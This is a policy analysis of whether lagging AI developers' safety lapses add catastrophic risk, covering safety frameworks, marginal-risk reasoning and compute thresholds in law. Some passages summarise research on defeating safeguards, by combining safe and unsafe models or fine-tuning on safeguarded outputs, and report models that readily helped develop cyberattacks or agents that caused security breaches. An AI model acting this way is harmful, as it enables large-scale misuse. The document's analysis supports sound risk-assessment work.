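# Whether Safety Lapses by AI Developers Behind the Frontier Matter for Catastrophic Risk

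## Which developers are behind the frontier, and what does it mean to defect from a safety norm?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a larger group builds comparable systems some months later. The leading companies have adopted precautions against catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI system that people can no longer stop. Many of the companies behind them take fewer of these precautions, or take them without publishing what they did. People disagree about whether this adds much to the risk of catastrophe. Some argue that it adds little, because a more careful company has already released systems that can do the same things. Others worry that a company behind the leaders may release its systems in a form nobody can recall, lose control of them, or tempt the leading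 companies to take less care.

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A *leader* is a developer whose best system is at the frontier. A *laggard* is a developer whose best system matches what a leader had some months earlier; the term implies no blame. The *lag* is how long after a leader a laggard reaches the same capability. Leaders keep some of their systems from the public, so the definition of the frontier includes those. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme.

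### Who stood where in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led by most measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and the two companies held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 46, the best score for a model with *open weights*. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. When a developer publishes them, as Moonshot was about to do, anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model.

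Models rank in a different order when users judge them. On the website Arena, people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's weekly summary, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places in the week of 23–29 November, and Meta's Muse Wonder tied on points with the third. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. Moonshot's best model was 22nd and Alibaba's was 26th. For building web pages, though, Anthropic was first, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was ninth, one place above OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek, xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) and Xiaomi had models between 22nd and 30th. Votes record what people like, which is a loose guide to what a model can do, and many of the gaps between neighbouring models are within the margin of error.

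These positions change quickly. In the web-page ranking for 9–15 November, which IT之家 also summarised, Moonshot's model was the highest-ranked Chinese one, at 12th. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November and overtook Moonshot, whose model had fallen to 17th by the end of the month. All three leading American developers released new top models in the same ten-day period.

Only some skills matter for catastrophic risk, and a general ranking can hide how models compare on them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, a wider gap than the general scores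 would suggest. Conversely, a model well behind overall may be strong in one dangerous skill. So "laggard" is best read as shorthand for a developer behind in most of the skills that matter. In late 2026 that group included Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China, Mistral in France, and xAI in the United States. Meta was a borderline case because it ranked near the top with Arena's voters but lower for web pages.

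### What the norms ask for

A *safety norm* is a practice that people expect of advanced AI developers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, whether or not the law requires it. Most of these norms appear in a developer's *safety framework*, a document that sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies that had a safety framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

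Nine of the twelve frameworks are based on capability thresholds. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

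Sixteen companies promised a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Many of them had no framework yet. The table below compares that promise, as METR records it, with what each developer has published. The entries for June 2026 come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, based on evidence up to 3 June. DeepSeek's entry is newer and comes from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), published on 4 December.

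| Developer | Joined the Seoul commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes | Published |
| Meta, xAI | Yes | Published |
| Mistral | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | Policy published 3 December 2026 |
| Moonshot, Xiaomi | No | None by December 2025 |

Besides publishing a framework, which states its intentions, a developer is expected to follow norms of conduct. One is to test a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities before release, since a weak attempt to elicit a capability will make the model look safer than it is. Developers behind the frontier rarely publish such results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found safety results tied to a named model for 31 of them,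 nine of which had results available by launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that the companies may have run tests in private and that SemiAnalysis offered no matching count for American developers.

Developers are also expected to add *safeguards* against misuse: training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting who has access. All twelve frameworks in METR's list cover these, but practice differs a good deal. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to develop working cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

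Eleven of the twelve frameworks include protecting model weights against theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the monitoring and access limits around it. Outsiders know little about which developers follow this norm, because companies seldom disclose their security measures and the Future of Life Institute did not try to assess them directly. For a developer that plans to publish its weights, the norm matters only until release.

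Some risks arise before any customer sees a model, so another norm is to take care with systems that a company uses internally. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, the level above "High", whether or not the company plans to release it. Eight of the twelve frameworks describe conditions under which the company would halt development altogether. The frameworks are also least developed in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that on loss of control most companies describe open research questions where one would expect precautions.

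The last norm is incident reporting. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed several cases in which their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had caused security breaches. No comprehensive federal rule required them to disclose these cases. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese regulations of 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A Chinese company could therefore comply fully without outsiders learning of an incident.

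### Degrees and kinds of defection

*Defection* means failing, wholly or partly, to follow a safety norm that others follow. The word comes from game theory, where a player defects by declining to cooperate. Defections vary widely in seriousness.

A company that never adopted a safety norm has not broken a promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies with safety frameworks and the Seoul signatories still without one. Mistral and Zhipu AI are on the second list, so they had committed to a framework and not produced it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi are on neither list. The difference may matter little to someone worried about a particular model, since the model can go untested in either case. It matters more for predicting what a company will do, because an unmet commitment is a reason to doubt the company's next one, and there is no such evidence about a company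 that never committed.

It is harder to establish that a company broke its safety framework than that it failed to publish one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its word. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody yet knows what a court would count as a violation. A company can also stay within its framework by rewriting it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, so defection is not limited to developers behind the frontier.

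Partial adoption is common. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from its training data and exercises. Moonshot says the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material, though no outsider has verified these results. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the reduced model still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot had taken a real precaution but was still about to publish a model more capable at cyberattack than its last.

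DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes further. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three tiers in each area:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. Publishing their weights needs further risk analysis, protective measures and the approval of a new ethics committee.
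- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. They also need the committee's approval, and an assessment must show a sufficient margin of safety.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to test models meant for open release with its online service's protections switched off, because those protections won't be included with the weights. This is a sensible test, though developers of closed models have less need for it. Enforcement remains an open question, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

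A developer without a safety framework may still be bound by rules. As Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* notes, many of the safeguards on Chinese models come from the state and do not depend on a company's goodwill. Official guidance has also moved towards catastrophic risk. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. But SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require a developer to assess a model because it has become very capable. For catastrophic risk, state rules are therefore only a partial substitute for safety norms.

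### Three routes from a lapse to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which somebody uses a laggard's model to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, for example. The lapses that matter here are skipped tests, weak safeguards and unprotected weights. How much harm they add depends on what help the attacker could have got elsewhere. A careless laggard changes little if another model gives the same help just as readily, but it may change a good deal if its model, though weaker, gives help that the leaders' models refuse.

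Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in a way that people cannot stop or reverse, can happen without an outside attacker. It can begin during training or internal use, where safeguards on the public product do not help. A leader's precautions also do not control other developers' systems, since monitoring at Anthropic does not restrain an agent running on DeepSeek's machines. However, if leaders have run equally capable systems for months without losing control of one, that is some evidence that such systems can be controlled, though the leaders may have monitored their systems more closely than a developer behind the frontier would.

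The remaining route to catastrophe is pressure on other developers. A leader that sees a rival gain ground by skipping precautions may skip some too. The catastrophe would then start with the leader's more powerful system, and the laggard's model might never hurt anyone. This risk depends less on the technical details of the lapse than on whether leaders notice it and fear being overtaken.

The length of the lag therefore affects each route differently. A long lag gives defenders time to prepare for misuse and makes a laggard easier for the leaders to ignore. It does much less to prevent loss of control, which depends on how capable the system is and how well its developer handles it. A year from now, a company that stays a year behind will have a system as capable as the one the leaders have today.

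## Why might a laggard's lapses add little risk?

By the time a laggard has a system as capable as today's best, the leaders will have had one for months. People who worry less about laggards think those months make most of the difference. Their argument, at its strongest, has five parts:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, so a leader has to deal with each of them before any laggard does.
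2. When a leader tests a model and releases it carefully, other people learn which of its capabilities are dangerous.
3. Defenders use the months before those capabilities spread, for example to fix flaws in software.
4. Determined attackers already get some help from the leaders' models, because no safeguards are perfect. A careless laggard gives these attackers little that they lacked.
5. Regulators and researchers have limited time and money, and they reduce risk more by spending it on the leaders.

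Someone can accept all five and still think a laggard's model is dangerous. The claim is that a skipped test or a missing safeguard matters much less at a laggard than at a leader. Different authors support different parts of the argument, and some attach conditions that weaken it as a whole.

### New dangers and the frontier

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for rules aimed at the most capable models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They defined a frontier model as a foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. They thought no model of 2023 had reached that point but the next generation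 might.

They focused on the next generation of models because training has unpredictable results. A model's average error falls smoothly as its developer uses more computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. A developer that trains the largest model yet may therefore produce a model with a dangerous skill that nobody has seen before, and may not discover the skill until it tests for it. If a laggard trains a similar model a year later, that model's skills are less likely to surprise anyone.

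Anderljung and colleagues consider making this a rule. Regulators would identify the most capable models that testing has shown to be safe, and exempt any new model they expect to perform worse. But a new model's performance is hard to predict. It may be trained with less computing power and data than an older model and still perform better, because its developer found a more efficient algorithm or chose the data well. Laggards often have less computing power than leaders, so they have good reason to look for such improvements.

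The White House's AI Action Plan also singles out the most capable systems. Its section on testing frontier models for national security risks warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks, and Bullock (2025) welcomes this section in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The plan also supports open-source AI, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Supporting open models while testing the most powerful ones makes sense if new dangers come mainly from the frontier.

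Anderljung and colleagues come close to the claim about laggards when they suggest exempting models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, partly to spare small and academic developers, "whose models will likely contribute very little to overall risk". At 2023 prices, that much computing would have cost around $100 million. But Alibaba and Moonshot are hardly in the same position as a university laboratory, and Anderljung and colleagues don't treat such companies as harmless. They warn that dangerous capabilities can spread quickly through publication, imitation and theft. They also expect that, once regulators know which capabilities are dangerous, they will be able to identify training runs likely to reproduce them, even if the resulting model would be behind the best. This supports starting with the leaders and extending the rules later, which is a weaker conclusion than the five-part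 argument requires.

### What the leaders find out first

A developer can't test a model for everything before release. Users find abilities that the developer missed, and later techniques add more. For example, people discovered that some models solve problems much better when told to work step by step, and giving a model a calculator or search engine can improve it without changing the model itself. A leader that releases a model to millions of people therefore learns things about it that no laboratory test would have shown.

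Anderljung and colleagues propose that if tests before release are inconclusive, the developer should restrict who can obtain the weights and watch closely for new techniques that make the model more dangerous. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, regulators could classify the model as posing no severe risk. A laggard one year behind would release its equivalent model just as the leader's year of monitoring ended. If monitoring had found no clear evidence of severe risk, the laggard's failure to run its own tests would matter less. If it had found such evidence, governments and software companies would at least know what to prepare for.

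This is the part of the argument that I would expect a laggard to rely on most, and it has limits.

A leader observes its own model with safeguards in place, so when the model refuses an attacker, nobody learns how much harm the attacker would have done with its help. Two models with similar overall scores can differ in a dangerous skill, so a year without incidents involving one is only indirect evidence about the other. Laggards can learn from a leader's findings only if the leader publishes them.

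### What a careless release adds

If a capability does turn out to be dangerous, how much harm a laggard adds depends on what attackers and defenders already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as existing technology or models whose weights are private. The paper is about open models, but the same reasoning applies to any laggard with weak safeguards.

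Their method has six steps, which they illustrate with software that finds security flaws automatically:

1. Identify the threat. Here, hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for this purpose.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers and pay people who report flaws.
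4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. They can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly favour attackers.

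They concluded that the added risk was low in this case, but the method is not designed to favour laggards. It led them to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made such images much easier to produce, developers could not recall the models, and good defences were hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. This showed that the case for large added risk was incomplete, but it did not show that the risk was small. Their finding on security flaws dates from early 2024. Since then, open-weight models have become able to carry out many steps of a simulated break-in on their own, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed. Anyone using the 2024 conclusion today would have to repeat the analysis, beginning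 with the assumption about who has the best tools.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also consider marginal risk in their safety frameworks, according to the Forum. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models, and Meta asks whether a model makes possible a harmful outcome that existing tools do not. DeepSeek's three tiers likewise depend on how a model compares with those of other developers.

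Writers on both sides of the debate over open models support the idea that attackers already get help from leading developers' models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a model is safe because its weights are private, since people can get around its safeguards. A company that monitors its users may also struggle to recognise misuse, because a criminal looking for flaws in a program may ask the same questions as the engineer who maintains it. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour much stricter rules, also describe users who find wordings that make a model ignore its restrictions.

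However, this point seems to conflict with the claim that defenders have time to prepare. If attackers can get past a leader's safeguards on the day of release, they have the capability before defenders have done anything. A laggard then adds little risk from those attackers, but only because the leader has already exposed everyone to them. Both claims can hold if they concern different attackers. Skilled attackers might defeat the leaders' safeguards at once, while unskilled ones have to wait for a model without safeguards. Defenders would then have time to prepare against the unskilled attackers, who are probably much more numerous.

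### The misuse risk as a formula

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the argument needs. For misuse, the yearly risk that a careless release adds is about

N × p × v(L)

where

- N is the number of malicious actors who newly gain access to the capability without safeguards;
- p is the chance that each of them causes a catastrophe in a given year, if the world is unprepared;
- L is the lead time in months, from the capability's first appearance at a leader until anyone can use it without safeguards;
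- v(L) is the share of the world's vulnerability that remains after that time. It is 1 if defenders have achieved nothing and 0 if they have removed the danger entirely.

Multiplying the three factors gives the expected number of catastrophes per year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one catastrophe that year. If the actors work independently, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − p × v)^N.

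The figures in this table are invented and serve only to show how the formula works.

| Situation | N | p | v(L) | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders have done nothing | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1% |
| Defenders have removed four fifths of the vulnerability | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Also, nine in ten of the actors already had access | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

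In the top row the exact chance is 0.995%, so the approximation costs almost nothing.

The argument works only if at least one of the three factors is small, or all of them are fairly small. N is small if most people who would misuse the model can already get the same help elsewhere. A leader's uneventful year of monitoring is a reason to think p is small. v is small if the lead time was long enough and defenders used it well. The conclusion can still hold if the estimate of one factor is wrong. In the last row, for example, the risk rises only to 0.1% if defences turn out to be useless.

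The result is also uncertain, because nobody has measured N, p or v very precisely for any real model. If each estimate is ten times too low, the true risk is a thousand times higher than the calculated one. Even a laggard that stays exactly a year behind will release more capable models each year, which raises p. The risk then stays constant only if defenders improve fast enough to lower v by the same factor.

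A small percentage risk can still mean serious harm. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people (another invented figure), a yearly risk of 0.02% amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year. Whether that justifies much attention depends on what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. If a team of inspectors could remove a larger risk at a leader, it should go there first. But if the leaders already have many inspectors and the laggards have none, the next inspector may do more good at a laggard. Justifying a focus on leaders therefore requires comparing what extra effort would achieve in each place, and the formula provides only part of that comparison.

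The formula N × p × v(L) leaves out two of the three routes to catastrophe, and the risk from either could be high even when the formula's value is low. The first is an AI system escaping its developer's control, which requires no malicious user and so could be a danger even if N were zero. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, so their low estimate for one kind of cyber risk does not apply to those scenarios. The second is that a laggard's conduct could persuade leaders to take less care.

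### Thresholds in law

Several laws reflect a judgement much like the fifth part of the argument. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

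Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold has none of these duties.

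The legislators explained in the bill's findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a California Legislature bill analysis, the legislator who wrote an earlier version likewise describes it as focused on well-resourced companies at the frontier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* interprets the scope as an attempt to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole, and Lawfare notes that the revenue threshold limits the law to the most significant companies. But the legislators also concede in the findings that models from companies that are smaller or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. They seem to have thought that regulating laggards could wait, which is a weaker claim than that laggards don't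 matter.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its main duties on large developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly. It has no revenue threshold, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. A laggard is therefore more likely to have duties in Europe than in California.

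Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, and people disagree about which way to move it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power, so models trained just below the threshold become more dangerous each year. They suggest lowering it over time. California's law would tend to raise it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they cover developers who are "themselves at the frontier". If legislators raised the threshold as the leaders advanced, a company that stayed a year behind could remain exempt indefinitely, even after its models surpassed those that the law covered in 2026. That would be reasonable if a year were always enough time to prepare. Otherwise, a threshold based on a model's capabilities makes more sense than one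 based on its developer's rank.

### Z.ai as a test case

These thresholds miss companies such as Z.ai, based in Beijing. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of California's threshold, so it would not count as a large frontier developer in 2026. Legislators had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. Z.ai would just have qualified on revenue under the lower figure.

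Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will be $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, Z.ai would first count as large in 2029. But investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it may well be able to afford a safety framework long before its revenue reaches the law's threshold.

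GLM-5.2 may have been capable enough to matter. It was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai published its weights in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested.

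Revenue is a poor guide to any of the factors in the formula. A company can earn little from a model that thousands of people download for free, so N can be high even when revenue is low. Compute is a better guide because it tends to rise with capability, and therefore with p. If GLM-5.2 took more than 10^26 operations to train, Z.ai would meet California's definition of a frontier developer and would have the lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents. If it took fewer, Z.ai would have no duties for that model under the California law, however capable the model was. In Europe, Z.ai's revenue would not affect whether the model posed systemic risk.

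The definitions in California's law depend on compute and revenue, and lowering either threshold would not make it easier for the state to inspect Z.ai's offices in Beijing or collect a fine. By contrast, an American company with Z.ai's revenue would escape the heavier duties even though California could easily enforce them. Brookings argues that the law works as a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. That reasoning applies much less to Chinese laggards, so including them would take both a different threshold and some way to enforce the law abroad.

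## Does careful release by a leader make careless release by a laggard harmless?

The case for worrying less about laggards assumes that once a leader has released a capability, releasing it again adds no risk. For misuse, that is true only if people could already use the capability without safeguards. If the capability exists only inside a company, outsiders can't misuse it unless they steal the model or get help from an employee. If it is available behind safeguards, anyone can use the model, but it refuses harmful requests and the company can close an abuser's account. If it is available without safeguards, the model helps anyone who asks.

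Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of an older Anthropic model, but it readily helped users develop attacks. Anyone whom Anthropic's safeguards would have stopped could now get similar help from GLM-5.2.

### How badly the leader's safeguards leak

Suppose a capability would create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe if everyone could use it without safeguards. A leader releases a model that has it, with safeguards that some attackers get past. Later, two laggards release equally capable models without safeguards, one after the other. The table uses invented figures to show how many percentage points each release adds to the yearly risk.

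| Share of the risk that gets past the leader's safeguards | Added by the leader | Added by the first laggard | Added by the second laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first laggard to release a model carelessly adds nearly all the misuse risk if the leader's safeguards nearly always work, but little if they often fail. A laggard's careless release therefore adds the least risk when the leader was careless too, so a leader's careful release is a poor excuse for it.

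The left-hand column gives a share of the risk, which can differ a lot from the share of attackers. If only 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers can defeat the leader's safeguards, but each is 49 times as dangerous as each of the other 980, those 20 account for half the risk, and the first laggard adds only the other half.

Nobody knows these shares well. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. A laggard knows even less about a leader's safeguards than the leader does, so it can't safely assume that they leak.

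### Added to what?

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023 technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

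The choice of baseline can change the answer. Compared with the technology of 2023, GLM-5.2 added all the help it gives an attacker beyond older tools, but compared with the riskiest model available in June 2026, it added only the help it gives beyond that model. The riskiest model may not be the most capable one, because a leader's model that refuses nearly all harmful requests may help attackers less than a weaker model that refuses none. A laggard that applies a post-AI baseline properly therefore has to consider the leader's safeguards as well as its capabilities.

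Researchers who measure misuse risk often start from a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates and case studies to estimate the risk of an attack without language models, then estimates how that risk changes when attackers have them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley that compared novices who could use several leading models on biosecurity tasks with novices who had only ordinary internet search. Such a trial can show how much AI helps overall, but it can't show what a careless release of one more model would add, because the first group had several models at once.

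For that narrower purpose, comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense, and other industries do something similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a European transport regulation principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Under GAMAB, standards rise as trains improve, because each new train is compared with good existing ones. A post-AI baseline instead compares a new model with the riskiest one available, so each careless release makes the test easier to pass.

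### How small additions accumulate

The Frontier Model Forum calls one danger of this approach "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to exceed a limit on marginal risk but together add a great deal. In an invented example, the yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe was 0.50% before modern AI, and every developer accepts that a new model may add at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk from the models already available.

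| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since before modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.85% | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.95% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.09% | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 1.20% | 0.11 | 0.70 |

Each release stays within the limit, but after six releases the risk has more than doubled. A developer that had gone straight to the sixth model would have added 0.70 points, nearly five times the limit.

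The outcome is worse if the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. If each model is allowed to raise the risk by a fifth, four releases can double it and thirteen can multiply it by more than ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline, and calls the practice a slippery slope for open-weight models in particular. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An absolute limit slows the growth but doesn't stop it, as the table shows.

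A careless laggard can speed this up in one step. If the third release had come from a developer that ignored the limit and added 0.50 points, every later developer would have measured its own addition from that higher level, and the addition would still have looked small. The Forum also says that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for all the others.

A fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023, would make the growth visible. But the Forum says that a developer that sticks to one may fall behind less careful rivals, and that a fixed baseline doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI. Alaga and Chen don't insist on one kind of baseline, but they ask developers to make clear which they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues say it is still an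 unsolved problem to measure risk in a way that stays comparable between companies and detects accumulation.

Risk creep shows that small additions to risk matter when there are many of them. But some careless releases add no risk, like the second laggard's in the earlier example.

### Can a second risky model really add nothing?

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for the added risk to be zero. They were considering a company that lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level, but the conditions apply equally to a laggard that releases a risky model after someone else has. They assume that the two models are equally capable.

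**Awareness.** Attackers must know about the risky model that is already available. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, since an attacker may use a famous model and never learn that an obscure one would have helped more. I think skilled attackers in 2026 usually do know, because they can read public rankings, and the British and American governments have publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But an amateur may use whichever assistant is already on their phone. If that assistant comes from a well-known laggard with weak safeguards, it adds risk even though a more obscure model would have given the same help.

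**Easy switching.** Attackers must be able to switch easily to the existing model. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but not always, and that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively hard. One reason, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), is that running and altering the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. If the only risky model needs a rack of expensive processors, a laggard adds a good deal of risk by offering an equally capable one through a cheap website without safeguards. The new release adds much less risk if somebody already offers the existing model through such a website.

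**No complementarities.** Using the two models together must be no better than using one. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, and cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which found that someone could do far more harm with a strong, safeguarded model and a weaker one that rarely refused than with either alone. On one harmful programming task, the best-known pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time on its own.

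This early result came from models that are now well out of date. Another AI model graded the programming results, though the researchers would have preferred security professionals. The gain also varied a lot. One of the weaker models succeeded about a quarter of the time by itself, and even the strongest partner raised that only to 31%. As laggards' models become more capable, some attackers may not need a second model.

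*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a later test on dangerous chemistry. An open model trained on the outputs of a safeguarded leading model closed about 40% of the gap between itself and a leading model with no restrictions. The gain was larger when the leading model was more capable. The safeguards still made a difference, because training on openly harmful material worked better.

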